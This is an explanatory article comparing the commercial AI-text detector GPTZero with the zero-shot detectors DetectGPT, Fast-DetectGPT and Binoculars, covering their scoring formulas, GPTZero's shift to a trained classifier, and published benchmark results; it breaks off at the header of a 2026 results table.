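# GPTZero compared with the zero-shot detectors DetectGPT, Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars

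## GPTZero: from measuring perplexity to a trained classifier

AI text detection means deciding from the words alone whether a person or a language model wrote a text. GPTZero is a commercial service that does this. Edward Tian, then an undergraduate at Princeton University, put it online in January 2023, about five weeks after ChatGPT appeared. *Superhuman buys GPTZero* (Dina, 2026) reported that Superhuman, formerly Grammarly, announced in June 2026 that it was buying the service. By that autumn GPTZero was a $30 million business, according to *We don't want to be a policeman of the Internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Three research methods, DetectGPT (2023), Fast-DetectGPT (2023) and Binoculars (2024), use published formulas for the same task. GPTZero's method was similar to theirs at first but later diverged, so any comparison has to specify the version of GPTZero.

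### Perplexity, and two ways to build a detector

A language model is a program that gives a probability to each possible next token of a text, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Run one over a finished text and it yields a probability for every token, given all the tokens before it. Perplexity condenses these into a single number for how surprising the text is to the model. For tokens $x_1, \dots, x_n$:

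$$\mathrm{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})\right)$$

The expression inside the brackets is the average negative log probability per token. A sentence has a perplexity of 2 if the model gives every token a probability of 1/2, and a perplexity of 100 if it gives every token a probability of 1/100.

A zero-shot detector takes probabilities like these from an existing language model and turns them into a score. It isn't trained on texts labelled "human" or "machine". A trained classifier learns from a large collection of such labelled texts which features distinguish the two. Eric Mitchell, who led the work on DetectGPT, doubted the trained approach because a classifier that worked across subjects and languages would need a huge amount of training data, according to Stanford HAI's *Human Writer or AI?*. *C-ReD* (2026), a Chinese detection benchmark,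 points out that zero-shot methods typically still use labelled data for calibration, which includes deciding what counts as a high score.

That decision is the threshold, the score at which a detector's classification changes from human to machine. The false positive rate is the share of human texts wrongly classified as machine-written, and recall is the share of machine texts caught. A laxer threshold raises both. According to company figures in Times Higher Education, OpenAI's early classifier had a recall of 26% and a false positive rate of 9%, a poor trade-off. Researchers often prefer AUROC, a measure that needs no threshold. It is the chance that a random machine text scores as more machine-like than a random human text, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0. AUROC is useful for ranking detectors, but a detector with a high AUROC can still have mediocre recall at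 a strict threshold, as happened with GPTZero.

### The January 2023 version

The first version of GPTZero computed two measures. One was perplexity, which it calculated for each sentence and for the whole text using a language model of the same general kind as ChatGPT. In a March 2023 company post, *Perplexity, burstiness, and statistical AI detection*, Tian explained perplexity with the unfinished sentence "Hi there, I am an AI". A language model would most likely continue with "assistant", which keeps perplexity low, while "potato" would raise it and make a human author more likely. Tian acknowledged that perplexity has no absolute scale but offered the rule of thumb that a text scoring above 85 is more likely than not to come from a person.

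The other quantity was burstiness, GPTZero's name for how much perplexity varies from sentence to sentence. Press accounts often described it as a mix of long and short sentences, which is related but not the same. Tian reasoned that a language model chooses every word by the same rule, so its text stays about equally predictable throughout. A person may write one predictable sentence but seldom writes pages of them. He suggested this is because short-term memory discourages people from writing similar things twice, though he offered the explanation more as philosophy than as a finding.

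GPTZero therefore treated low, even perplexity as a sign of machine writing. Michigan Public (2023) explained that text scores low when it is familiar to the model from its training data. Plenty of human writing is also familiar to the model, so a low score doesn't show that a machine wrote the text.

Raschka, a machine learning researcher who reviewed the detectors of the time, noted that the early version of GPTZero returned a perplexity score and a plot of each sentence's score, and left readers to decide whether the text was AI-generated. He considered this an advantage because it made people compare similar texts instead of trusting a label.

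In Tech & Learning's *What is GPTZero?*, Tian put the false positive rate below 2% but warned teachers against "making definitive decisions" with something he had built over the holidays. iSchools' *News Feature* reports that the figure came from a test on BBC articles and articles that ChatGPT wrote from the same headlines. Professional news copy from one broadcaster is very different from a sixteen-year-old's essay, so the figure was of little use to schools. An updated model soon followed, which Tian described as "trained and tested with student written essays". He claimed that it classified 99% of human texts and 85% of AI texts correctly, which means a false positive rate of 1% and a recall of 85%. Rashmee quoted the statement sceptically in *Right now, it's hard to rely on apps that claim to detect*, after trying the tool on a ChatGPT sonnet. As the word "trained" indicates, the developers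 were already adjusting the product to particular kinds of text early in 2023.

In a January newsletter, *new year, new features, new model*, Edward Tian conceded that the beta did poorly on edge cases, short texts and machine text that someone had later edited. The Daily Princetonian reported that on 15 January the team released GPTZeroX, which highlighted the passages most likely to come from a machine. The company now says its first highlighting used a hidden Markov model, a statistical method that infers a sequence of unseen states from a sequence of observations.

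### When the method changed

The change took a few months, and company documents date it fairly well. *Deep Learning Model Updates* (Cui, 2023), by GPTZero's co-founder and chief technology officer Alex Cui, reports that the team added deep learning to the existing statistical approach in June 2023. The training material came from the web, partners in education, and language models including Llama and GPT-4. On a set of GPT-4 texts and paired human texts, the AUROC rose from 0.85 to 0.95. Even with the higher AUROC, the new model caught only a little more than 60% of the GPT-4 texts at a threshold that correctly passed 99% of the human texts.

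Cui's *GPTZero Improves with Diverse Data, Surpasses Competitor AI Detectors* reports that a further deep learning model went live on 22 August. In a conference talk a month later, *Humans Deserve the Truth*, Cui (2023) summed up the method as large datasets of human and AI text, deep learning models, matching against known human sources, and constant patching of tricks for evading detection, with no mention of perplexity. According to GPTZero's *How do I interpret burstiness or perplexity?*, the company dropped both measures altogether in autumn 2023, so the hybrid phase ran from June, or somewhat earlier, until then. The title of Tian and Cui's 2023 write-up, "Towards detection of AI-generated text using zero-shot and supervised methods" (cited in Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2023), *Fast-DetectGPT*), reflects that phase, with "supervised" meaning trained on labelled examples.

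"Perplexity-based" thus correctly describes the GPTZero of early 2023 but not the current product. Many papers still use the term. An early example is the survey *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection*, which listed GPTZero among zero-shot perplexity methods in October 2023, just as this stopped being true. The company has done little to clear this up. Tian's March 2023 post is still online and describes perplexity in the present tense as the detector's "first layer", below a notice that the detector no longer uses it. GPTZero's page for researchers, *Make groundbreaking insights with AI detection*, explains AI detectors in general by perplexity and burstiness before mentioning that GPTZero has a proprietary model.

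### The system in the February 2026 paper

The fullest public account of the present design is Adam, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *GPTZero*, a paper by the company's staff and collaborators.

GPTZero's training database holds about 16 million news documents, 8 million web articles, 2.8 million encyclopedia texts and 1.25 million academic texts, plus much smaller sets of essays (234,000), reviews, question-and-answer texts and conversations. Essays, the kind of text that made GPTZero famous, make up less than 1% of the total. Their share of the text used in training may differ, because the developers choose how much of each domain to use. The human texts come from public datasets. Some of the machine texts do too, and the company generates others by prompting models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and open-source developers.

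The next step is cleaning the data, which matters because a trained classifier can learn accidental differences between human and machine texts. In one collection of scientific papers, the human texts were all in lower case with stray spaces around the punctuation, while the machine texts had normal capitals and spacing. A classifier trained on that collection would learn to spot stray spaces, so it would score very well on similar data and be useless elsewhere. Adam and colleagues look for such differences with statistical checks and by reading samples.

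The classifier sorts each document into one of three classes: Human, AI or Mixed. The Mixed class removes an ambiguity in two-way detectors, where "50% AI" may mean that half the text is machine-written or that the detector is 50% confident that all of it is. The AI class has three subclasses: Pure AI, AI Paraphrased (machine text that a machine has reworded) and Polished (human text that a language model has tidied up). To build examples of Polished text, the developers have a language model improve a human document and keep the result only if its similarity to the original, measured by character edits, falls between two limits. The lower limit excludes text changed so much that it is effectively machine-written, and the upper limit keeps the classifier from learning to flag nearly untouched human writing.

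GPTZero classes Polished text as a type of AI text. When the classifier is unsure of the finer class, the system falls back on the broader one, so a student who wrote an essay and had a chatbot fix the grammar could have it labeled simply "AI".

Training covers documents and sentences at once. For each document the classifier outputs three probabilities, one per main class, and for each sentence a single probability that it is machine-written. The quantity that training minimises is

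$$L = L_d + \alpha L_s$$

where $L_d$ is the penalty for wrong document verdicts, $L_s$ the penalty for wrong sentence verdicts, and $\alpha$ a weight that sets how much the sentences count. Both penalties are cross-entropies: they grow as the classifier gives less probability to the correct label. Sentences get only two classes because nobody has a good definition of a mixed sentence. One pass through the network then produces both kinds of verdict.

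The developers also train the classifier on machine-generated text altered to evade detection. They have language models paraphrase the text, sometimes by translating it through up to four languages in sequence, and they include output from specialized paraphrasing models and commercial "humanizer" services. The hardest examples come from attacks that use the detector's internals to choose which words to replace.

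After release, users can dispute a verdict, and the developers cluster the disputed documents to find the kinds of text where the detector fails, which guides what they collect next. They also retrain the detector when new language models come out. According to Napier (2025), in *GPTZero detects GPT-5 even better in our August update*, GPTZero caught 95% of GPT-5 text on the company's own benchmark before it was trained on any, with false positives under 1%, and over 97% after retraining.

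In the last step, after classification, a remapping function adjusts the three document probabilities and turns low-confidence AI and Mixed verdicts into Human. Adam and colleagues defend this on the ground that most users never set their own threshold and that a false accusation can do real harm. The remapping mainly changes which errors the detector makes, with fewer false accusations but more machine text passing as human. It also brings stated confidence slightly closer to actual accuracy, with the average gap shrinking from 0.074 to 0.070 on 27,000 samples.

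### Why train at all?

Adam and colleagues justify using a trained classifier by citing its "superior in-distribution performance" compared with zero-shot methods, meaning its performance on texts that resemble the training data. They weaken this claim in their limitations section, where they call in-distribution results "overly optimistic" and say that such results do not distinguish between detectors that perform very differently on unfamiliar texts. They also name weak older language models such as GPT-2 as a possible blind spot.

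A zero-shot detector should have an advantage over a trained classifier on unfamiliar text, because it has no training set for the text to differ from. *DetectGPT* (Mitchell, Lee and colleagues, 2023) argues this, reporting that its method was mostly unaffected by a change from English to German. GPTZero tries to reduce the amount of unfamiliar text by collecting more data and retraining often. That can work for a company with a steady stream of users and disputes, but the company has to keep doing it. GPTZero's support pages still state that most of the training data is English prose by adults and that accuracy is better on such text.

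### What users get, and what stays secret

A research method such as Binoculars produces one number for a passage, while GPTZero gives a verdict of human, AI or mixed with a probability for each, a confidence category, and highlighted sentences. The company tunes the "highly confident" category so that the average error rate is below 1% on its internal test data, according to GPTZero's product page. The Deep Scan feature estimates how much each sentence moved the document towards an AI verdict. This differs from the sentence's own probability, because a sentence can look machine-written and still hardly affect the document's verdict. This detail is useful to a teacher discussing a result with a student, but the company rates its sentence verdicts as less accurate than its document verdicts and advises against punishing students based on either.

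The company does not disclose GPTZero's architecture, its training settings, most of the prompts behind its machine texts, the proportions of paraphrased material or how Deep Scan works. Anyone with suitable hardware can recompute a Fast-DetectGPT score and see which tokens produced it, but outsiders can test GPTZero only by submitting texts and recording the results. The product also keeps changing. The English tests in the February 2026 paper used version 4.1b, which version 5.0 has since replaced. The company gives researchers free access for such testing, and its bounty page offers $100 for each accepted 300-word example of published human writing that version 5.0 classifies as AI-generated.

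## How the three research methods compute their scores

Raw perplexity, the measure behind GPTZero's first version, depends on the prompt as well as on who wrote the text. In *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. Measured with Falcon, an open language model, the answer had a log-perplexity of 2.20 (a perplexity of about 9), which is above the average for human text. The prompt makes this combination predictable, but a detector has only the answer, and without the prompt the combination is so unlikely that the text looks human. Other text has very low perplexity whoever writes it, such as "4, 5, 6" after "1, 2, 3".

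Raw perplexity does better on ordinary prompts than this example suggests. In the same paper, it ranked ChatGPT texts against human ones almost perfectly and fell well behind only at very strict thresholds.

DetectGPT, Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars all replace raw perplexity with a measure of how probable a text is relative to what a model would be expected to write in its place. They differ in how they obtain the baseline for this comparison.

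### DetectGPT: comparing a text with its rewrites

DetectGPT compares a passage with slightly reworded versions of itself. It hides random two-word spans until 15% of the words are gone, and T5, a model built for filling gaps, writes replacements. It repeats this about 100 times. Another language model, the scoring model, then gives a log probability to the original and to every rewrite. With $k$ rewrites $\tilde{x}_1, \dots, \tilde{x}_k$ of a passage $x$, the score is

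$$d(x) = \log p(x) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \log p(\tilde{x}_i)$$

If the scoring model itself generated the passage, most rewrites should be less probable than the original, which makes $d$ clearly positive. Rewrites of a human passage may be more or less probable than the original, so $d$ should be near zero. The final version divides $d$ by $\tilde{\sigma}$, the standard deviation of the rewrites' log probabilities, because these vary much more for some passages than for others. According to *DetectGPT*, this normalisation typically adds about 0.02 to the AUROC.

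*DetectGPT* interprets the score as curvature. In a landscape where each possible passage is a point and height is log probability, machine text sits near a hilltop, where a small step in any direction leads down, while human text sits on a slope, where some steps lead up and others down. The average drop over random steps estimates how sharply the ground bends downwards (formally, half the negative trace of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives). *DetectGPT* calls this negative curvature and *Fast-DetectGPT* calls it positive, but both mean a local peak.

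The derivation treats passages as points in a continuous space of meanings and T5's rewrites as symmetric random steps in that space. This is a loose approximation, but it explains why the rewrites have to make sense. Filling the gaps with random words would lower the probability of any text, whether a person or a model wrote it, and detection was poor when Mitchell's team tried this.

DetectGPT also offers a less geometric interpretation, in which language models accidentally watermark their own text. A model gives extra probability to one of many equally good phrasings, and rewriting the passage reveals this bias.

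DetectGPT is slow. Changing one word changes the context of every later word, so the scoring model has to process each of the 100 rewrites from scratch.

### Fast-DetectGPT: comparing each token with its alternatives

Fast-DetectGPT leaves the passage as it is. At each position it takes the preceding tokens as given and compares the actual token with all the tokens that could have stood there. A language model computes those probabilities anyway when it processes a text, so a single pass is enough. The score is

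$$d(x) = \frac{\log p(x) - \tilde{\mu}}{\tilde{\sigma}}$$

where $\tilde{\mu}$ is the log probability to expect if a model had drawn the token at every position, and $\tilde{\sigma}$ is the standard deviation around it:

$$\tilde{\mu} = \sum_j \tilde{\mu}_j, \qquad \tilde{\mu}_j = \sum_v q(v \mid x_{<j}) \log p(v \mid x_{<j})$$

$$\tilde{\sigma}^2 = \sum_j \Big( \sum_v q(v \mid x_{<j}) \log^2 p(v \mid x_{<j}) - \tilde{\mu}_j^2 \Big)$$

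Here $j$ runs over positions and $v$ over the vocabulary, $p$ is the scoring model, and $q$ is the model that supplies the alternatives. $p$ and $q$ can be the same model; if they differ, each needs one pass. By default, the published method estimates the sums from 10,000 random alternatives, but *Fast-DetectGPT* found almost identical accuracy with the exact formula.

In a toy example, one model fills both roles and assigns probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to the three words in its vocabulary at every position. For 20 tokens, $\tilde{\mu}$ is −16.04 and $\tilde{\sigma}$ is 3.14.

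| Times the text uses the likeliest / second / third word | log p(x) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 20 / 0 / 0 | −7.13 | 2.8 |
| 14 / 4 / 2 | −16.04 | 0 |
| 10 / 5 / 5 | −23.13 | −2.3 |

In the middle row, a text sampled exactly from the scoring model's probabilities contains the three words about 14, 4 and 2 times, so such texts score 0 on average. In *AdaDetectGPT*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025) use a central limit theorem to show more generally that the scores of such texts approach a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 as the texts get longer. The detector can therefore separate human from machine text only if human text scores below 0, or if the generator uses likely words more often than the scoring model's probabilities imply.

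*Fast-DetectGPT* instead reports scores near 3 for machine text and near 0 for human text. The score for human text is plausible because language models learn from such text, and a well-calibrated model should be right on average about how surprising it is. The score for machine text is harder to explain. The paper doesn't discuss it, and there seems to be no published explanation. One possible cause is generation software that drops unlikely tokens before sampling, which would have this effect. But the paper tests that kind of sampling separately, which suggests that its main texts were generated without it.

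The discrepancy matters when setting a threshold. The midpoint between the reported averages is 1.5, and by the normal approximation only about 7% of texts sampled exactly from the scoring model would score above that.

### Binoculars: dividing instead of subtracting

Binoculars also compares the actual surprise of a text with an expected surprise, where surprise means negative log probability. It divides one by the other:

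$$B(x) = \frac{-\frac{1}{n}\sum_j \log p(x_j \mid x_{<j})}{-\frac{1}{n}\sum_j \sum_v q(v \mid x_{<j}) \log p(v \mid x_{<j})}$$

Binoculars divides the log-perplexity of the text under a scoring model $p$ by the log cross-perplexity, which measures how improbable tokens drawn from a second model $q$ would be under $p$. The two models must share a vocabulary. In the standard setup, $p$ is Falcon-7B-Instruct, which is trained to follow instructions, and $q$ is the plain Falcon-7B. Binoculars classifies text scoring below 0.901 as machine-written. Hans and colleagues chose this threshold for the best accuracy on collections of labelled human and machine texts.

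The capybara text scores 0.73. Its log-perplexity is 2.20, so its expected surprise is about 3.0. The subject is odd, but the wording is much less surprising than two Falcon models would predict for a text this odd. Binoculars correctly classifies it as AI-written, while DetectGPT classified it as human and GPTZero gave it a 49.7% chance of being AI-written. This is a single example, and the Binoculars team chose it.

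The same paper scores eleven well-known human texts. The table below shows four of them with the capybara text, and the difference column is expected minus actual surprise.

| Text | Actual surprise | Expected surprise | Difference | Ratio | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 on the capybara | 2.20 | about 3.0 | about 0.8 | 0.73 | machine |
| US Constitution | 0.668 | 0.879 | 0.211 | 0.76 | machine |
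| Passage from the *Cosmos* series | 2.391 | 2.828 | 0.438 | 0.85 | machine |
| "Blowin' in the Wind" | 1.117 | 1.219 | 0.102 | 0.92 | human |
| "To Fall in Love with You" | 3.297 | 3.266 | −0.031 | 1.01 | human |

The Constitution appears so often in training data that language models have more or less memorised it, and it is classified as clearly machine-written. Martin Luther King's "I have a dream" speech is also misclassified, bringing the total to three wrong verdicts in eleven. The two Bob Dylan songs show that fame alone doesn't determine the verdict. "Blowin' in the Wind" has a much lower perplexity than the unreleased "To Fall in Love with You", but it still passes as human because its expected surprise is also low.

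Binoculars classifies the Constitution as machine-written, which is wrong if the question is whether a person wrote it. Hans and colleagues defend the result by saying that Binoculars detects text a language model would be likely to produce, which includes memorised text. This may even be useful for filtering copied material. Binoculars also gives odd scores to strings of random tokens, which average about 1.35. That is further to the human side than human writing, which scores around 1.

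### Two quantities, one difference and one ratio

Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars look quite different on paper but use almost the same ingredients. Write $I$ for actual surprise per token and $H$ for expected surprise per token. As Wang, Rushing and colleagues (2026), in *Local Entropy Fluctuations for Black-Box LLM-Generated Text Detection*, set out, the top of the Fast-DetectGPT fraction is $n(H - I)$ and the Binoculars score is $I/H$. If both detectors ran on the same pair of models, then

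$$H - I = H(1 - B)$$

and a difference of 0 would correspond to a ratio of 1. *When Less is More* (2026) derives the same expression for the difference in the case where one model does both jobs. That case also explains the name of an older baseline: when $p$ and $q$ are identical, $H$ is the model's entropy, its average uncertainty about the next token. Fast-DetectGPT's numerator is then just log-likelihood plus entropy, two measures that researchers had used separately for years. *Fast-DetectGPT* admits that its authors did not expect such a simple sum to work so well.

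The two forms can still rank texts differently. The Constitution looks more machine-like than the *Cosmos* passage by ratio but less machine-like by difference, because the same proportional gap is a larger absolute gap in a text with high expected surprise. Dividing by $\tilde{\sigma}$ matters less. Wang and colleagues found that dropping the division had a negligible effect, while *Fast-DetectGPT* reports a 10% relative improvement from it in an ablation.

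The 2023 score is still in use. *FIBER*  (2026), a recent detector that combines several kinds of evidence, keeps it as the main signal.

### Do machines choose likelier words than people?

All three methods assume, in some form, that language models favour statistically likely words more than human writers do. *Fast-DetectGPT* argues that a model reproduces the collective habits of everyone whose writing is in its training data, while an individual writes with particular intentions and has no reason to pick the statistically favoured word.

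Whether machine text has lower perplexity than human text depends heavily on the generation settings. In *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts*, Dubois, Yvon and Piantanida (2025) took 2,000 human texts and had Llama-3.2-3B write 37 counterparts to each, all with different settings. One setting is temperature, which raises every probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results; values below 1 shift weight towards likely tokens. At temperature 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, machine text had an average perplexity of 38, compared with 14 for human text. The machine average fell to 11 at temperature 0.9 and 4 at 0.7.

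With plain sampling, the machine's words were on average *less* predictable than the human ones. A few very unpredictable passages can inflate an average perplexity, and the study shows signs of this, with one setting at 307 between neighbouring settings at 6 and 20. Still, the direction of the effect is clear enough. Much of what the detectors pick up comes from how software selects tokens, in addition to anything in the model itself. *The Truncation Blind Spot* (2026) makes the related point that software that cuts off unlikely tokens excludes choices that people make.

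A mild penalty on repeated words lowered Binoculars' AUROC to 0.07, meaning that it rated the human text as more machine-like than the machine text in 93% of comparisons.

Training after the initial phase seems to make a model's text easier to detect. Fast-DetectGPT did much better on text from ChatGPT than on text from the older GPT-3, and the paper suggests that instruction training and human feedback may skew a model towards high-probability tokens.

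Detectors that use only log probabilities can also miss obvious differences between human and machine text. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a language with only two words, yes and no. If the machine uses each half the time, both words have the same log probability, so such a detector couldn't distinguish its text from that of a person who said yes nine times in ten, even though counting the words would easily do so. Their remedy, AdaDetectGPT, keeps the Fast-DetectGPT formula but first passes each log probability through a function learned from human texts. This loses some of the simplicity of a zero-shot method, since somebody has to collect those texts.

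### Does another model make a good stand-in?

In the white-box setting, the scoring model is the source model, the one that wrote the machine text. In the black-box setting, the source model is unknown or inaccessible, so a different model computes the score. Real use is nearly always black-box, since a teacher doesn't know which chatbot a student used and the full probabilities of the strongest models aren't public.

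DetectGPT was designed for the white-box setting, where the model that generated the text also scores it, and *DetectGPT* reports lower accuracy with every other scorer it tested. Fast-DetectGPT handles mismatched scorers better, but its AUROC on news text from Llama-13B still fell from 0.95 when Llama scored its own output to 0.73 with GPT-J and GPT-Neo as fixed stand-ins. Bao's team suspects that the training data of Llama and the stand-ins overlap too little. Hans and colleagues similarly suggest that Binoculars works on unfamiliar models because most models share an architecture and much of their web data. Binoculars often classifies machine text as human in languages that Falcon handles badly.

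The statistical guarantees are also weaker here. The theorem about scores averaging 0 assumes that the scorer and the source are the same model, and even then it limits only the share of machine texts missed. *Detecting LLM-Generated Text with Performance Guarantees* (2026), by four of the AdaDetectGPT authors, notes that neither Fast-DetectGPT nor AdaDetectGPT controls the type-I error, which in this field usually means the false positive rate.

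A stand-in model also scores the text without the prompt, which is the problem in the capybara example. Hans and colleagues describe their ratio as fairly invariant to the prompt, because an odd subject raises both expected and actual surprise. Wang and colleagues tested this by having OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct continue the same human-written openings with and without an instruction around them. The instruction left actual surprise largely unchanged but lowered expected surprise, so the scores of machine text moved towards the human range on both Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars. The correction for subject matter works when the odd subject is visible in the text, but it seems to do little about the other effects of a hidden instruction.

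The reason expected surprise falls is less settled. Expected surprise is the sum of one model's entropy and the disagreement between the two models. Wang and colleagues found that either one could shrink, and that both did on news summaries. By the formula, more disagreement should by itself make a text look more machine-like. This seems to conflict with Dubois and colleagues' data, in which detection was worst where the two models disagreed most. Their hardest settings probably produced strange text, in which actual surprise rose even faster than expected surprise.

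Wang and colleagues propose a replacement that measures how sharply a model's uncertainty rises and falls from token to token, relative to its average. They take large swings as a sign of machine writing, whereas GPTZero's burstiness measure counted evenness from sentence to sentence as the sign.

### Length and rewording

Each of these scores is a sum or an average over tokens, so it is noisy on short texts. In the three-word example, a 16/3/1 mix scores 1.0 on 20 tokens, which faithful sampling would often produce by chance. The same proportions over 320 tokens score 4.1, because the Fast-DetectGPT score grows with the square root of the length. The Binoculars ratio doesn't grow with length, but it varies less on longer texts.

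DetectGPT has a problem with longer passages. A 300-word passage has about 22 gaps to fill at once, and T5 may not reliably fill more than about 20. *DetectGPT* suggests filling them in several rounds.

The last assumption is that nobody has reworked the text. Each method relies on traces of one model's token choices, and an editor or a paraphrasing program replaces those choices. To imitate editing, Mitchell's team had T5 replace five-word spans in machine-written news, and DetectGPT's AUROC stayed above 0.8 with nearly a quarter of the text replaced. But T5 is a language model, so its substitutions may not resemble a person's. Prompting for a different style did little harm to Binoculars, and a request to write like a pirate raised the share of missed texts by one percentage point. Hans and colleagues did not test deliberate attempts to evade detection and say they guarantee nothing against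 a motivated adversary.

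## Tests run by the detectors' own authors

Three of the four papers behind these detectors compare a zero-shot method with GPTZero, and each ranks its own detector first. *Fast-DetectGPT* ranked GPTZero below its own method on text from 2023, as did Hans and colleagues, who built Binoculars. In February 2026 Adam and colleagues, writing for GPTZero, reported that Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars missed most of the machine text that GPTZero caught. These results can all be accurate, because GPTZero and the models that generated the text both changed a great deal in between. But each team also chose its own texts, settings and measure of success.

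### DetectGPT and the open models of early 2023

The DetectGPT paper, published in January 2023, did not test GPTZero, which appeared the same month. The paper's main experiment used 500 news articles, 500 Wikipedia paragraphs and 500 stories from a Reddit forum. Five open language models, from GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) to GPT-NeoX (20 billion), continued these human texts from their first 30 tokens. The setting was white-box, meaning DetectGPT scored each model's output using that same model.

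On news, *DetectGPT* reports an average AUROC of 0.97, against 0.87 for the best earlier method, which used how highly the model ranked each token. The lead was smaller on Wikipedia text (0.92 against 0.87) and almost vanished on stories (0.97 against 0.96). Text from larger models was harder to detect. On Wikipedia text, the detector's AUROC fell from 0.99 for GPT-2 to 0.79 for GPT-NeoX.

Mitchell's team also tested DetectGPT on text from two models with about 175 billion parameters, GPT-3 and Jurassic-2 Jumbo, using 150 examples per dataset. DetectGPT averaged 0.83, compared with 0.82 for the better of two classifiers that OpenAI had trained on GPT-2 output. The team could not test the method on ChatGPT's text because ChatGPT's interface did not return the probabilities it needs.

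DetectGPT's advantage over simpler scores depended on the temperature at which the machine text was sampled. In the main experiment, which used temperature 1, DetectGPT did much better than plain likelihood (the average log probability per token, in effect raw perplexity). When Bao's team repeated the comparison at temperature 0.8, with the same five source models and three kinds of text, plain likelihood averaged 0.98 and DetectGPT 0.96, although DetectGPT needs 100 rewrites per passage and plain likelihood needs none.

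### Fast-DetectGPT against GPTZero

*Fast-DetectGPT*, from October 2023, first repeated the white-box test on the five open models. The new method's average AUROC was 0.989, compared with 0.955 for DetectGPT. The paper calls this a relative improvement of about 75%, meaning that the new method closed three-quarters of DetectGPT's gap to a perfect score. With fixed stand-in models as scorers, the averages were 0.97 for Fast-DetectGPT and 0.87 for DetectGPT.

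The speed difference was much larger. On a single A100 graphics card, DetectGPT took 79,113 seconds (about 22 hours) to score the news texts for all five source models, while Fast-DetectGPT took 233 seconds (about four minutes). If each run covered 500 human and 500 machine texts, that is about 16 seconds per passage for DetectGPT and 0.05 seconds for Fast-DetectGPT. GPTZero was not in this test. Adam and colleagues report a median response time of 0.48 seconds for GPTZero under load, but this includes request handling and isn't directly comparable.

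Bao's team compared GPTZero with the zero-shot methods on text from OpenAI's models, using the black-box setting for the zero-shot methods. From each model they collected 150 news texts, 150 stories and 150 answers to biomedical questions. The table shows AUROC averaged over these three domains.

| Source model | Fast-DetectGPT | GPTZero | Plain likelihood | DetectGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.82 |
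| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| GPT-3 | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.78 |

With samples this small, the standard error is between 0.015 and 0.02 for a single AUROC near 0.9 and about 0.01 for a three-domain average. Fast-DetectGPT's lead of 0.02 over GPTZero on GPT-4 text could therefore be chance, but its lead on GPT-3 text is too large to be chance.

On ChatGPT text, plain likelihood, the simplest score in the field, did about as well on average as GPTZero, a commercial product (0.936 against 0.935). The likelihoods came from GPT-Neo, a free model from 2021 with 2.7 billion parameters.

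GPTZero did better than plain likelihood on ChatGPT news (0.995 against 0.958) and worse on ChatGPT stories (0.929 against 0.974), so it was not simply computing likelihood. It was the best detector in the comparison on news, and it beat Fast-DetectGPT on GPT-4 news by 0.98 to 0.91. On GPT-4 stories, GPTZero scored 0.83 and Fast-DetectGPT 0.96. Bao's team guessed that GPTZero's training data was mainly news.

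The GPT-3 result supports the same conclusion. GPTZero scored 0.50, no better than chance, on texts where plain likelihood scored 0.75. A detector that relied on perplexity should have picked up some of that signal. The version that Bao's team tested was probably already relying on its trained component, which had apparently not learned to recognise GPT-3. *Fast-DetectGPT* gives neither a version number nor a query date for GPTZero, so this is an inference.

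The paper also reports that Fast-DetectGPT detected 87% of ChatGPT stories at a false positive rate of 1%, and 98% at a rate of 10%. The 87% is a rough figure because 1% of the 150 human stories is only one or two texts.

### Binoculars and the case against AUROC

Hans and colleagues' main measure was recall at a false positive rate of 0.01%, which would mean one false accusation per 10,000 human texts. Their main test used three collections of human and ChatGPT writing published with another detector, Ghostbuster. Binoculars caught 95% of the ChatGPT texts in the news collection, 93% in the story collection and 98% in the student essay collection.

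Binoculars outperformed GPTZero, which Hans and colleagues had queried in September 2023, around the time the company was dropping perplexity. They thought the comparison favored GPTZero because they understood the product to be tuned to ChatGPT. Binoculars' lead was mostly at strict thresholds. Several detectors scored about the same on F1, which combines recall with the share of "machine-written" verdicts that are correct.

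They object to relying on AUROC because false accusations do the most harm and AUROC barely reflects them. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 human texts look more machine-like than half of the machine texts, and that every other pair of human and machine texts is ranked correctly. The AUROC is then 0.995, close to a perfect 1, but a threshold that flags none of the human texts detects at most half of the machine texts.

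Raw perplexity, measured with a Llama-2 model, had an AUROC of 0.99 on the essays. It caught 90% of the machine-written essays at a false positive rate of 1%, but only 42% at a rate of 0.1%. Binoculars, whose AUROC rounds to 1.00, caught 98% at the 0.1% rate.

The argument is sound, but the sample is too small to measure a false positive rate of 0.01%. The news collection has 2,500 human texts, so a single false positive would be a rate of 0.04%. In practice, the test measures recall with no false positives in the sample. A threshold that flags none of the 2,500 human texts could still have a true error rate of up to about 0.12%, or one in 800, at 95% confidence.

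The results for GPT-4 are harder to interpret because two tests of Binoculars gave very different results. At its standard threshold, Binoculars detected 89.57% of existing GPT-4 texts from Open Orca, a public collection of prompts and model answers. For an appendix, the team used GPT-4 in March 2024 to generate 129 new answers to prompts from the same collection, and Binoculars detected 54 (42%). It detected 125 of 129 new answers (97%) from Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro.

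The fall from 90% to 42% is too large to be explained by chance in a sample of 129. OpenAI may have changed GPT-4 after the older answers were collected, or the new sample may have differed in length or subject. Hans and colleagues note the high miss rate but don't explain it. Their main text gives the 89.57% figure, so readers who skip the appendix get a much more favorable impression of the detector. The newer figure was an early sign that a detector built on fixed scoring models might become less accurate as language models change.

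### GPTZero's test in February 2026

By 2026 the results above were out of date. Adam and colleagues tested GPTZero 4.1b on text from GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 Fast. They used five domains, each with 1,000 human texts and 1,000 machine texts, 250 from each model. They did not include DetectGPT. Each cell below gives AUROC, then recall.

| Domain | GPTZero | Binoculars | Fast-DetectGPT |
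|---|---|---|---|
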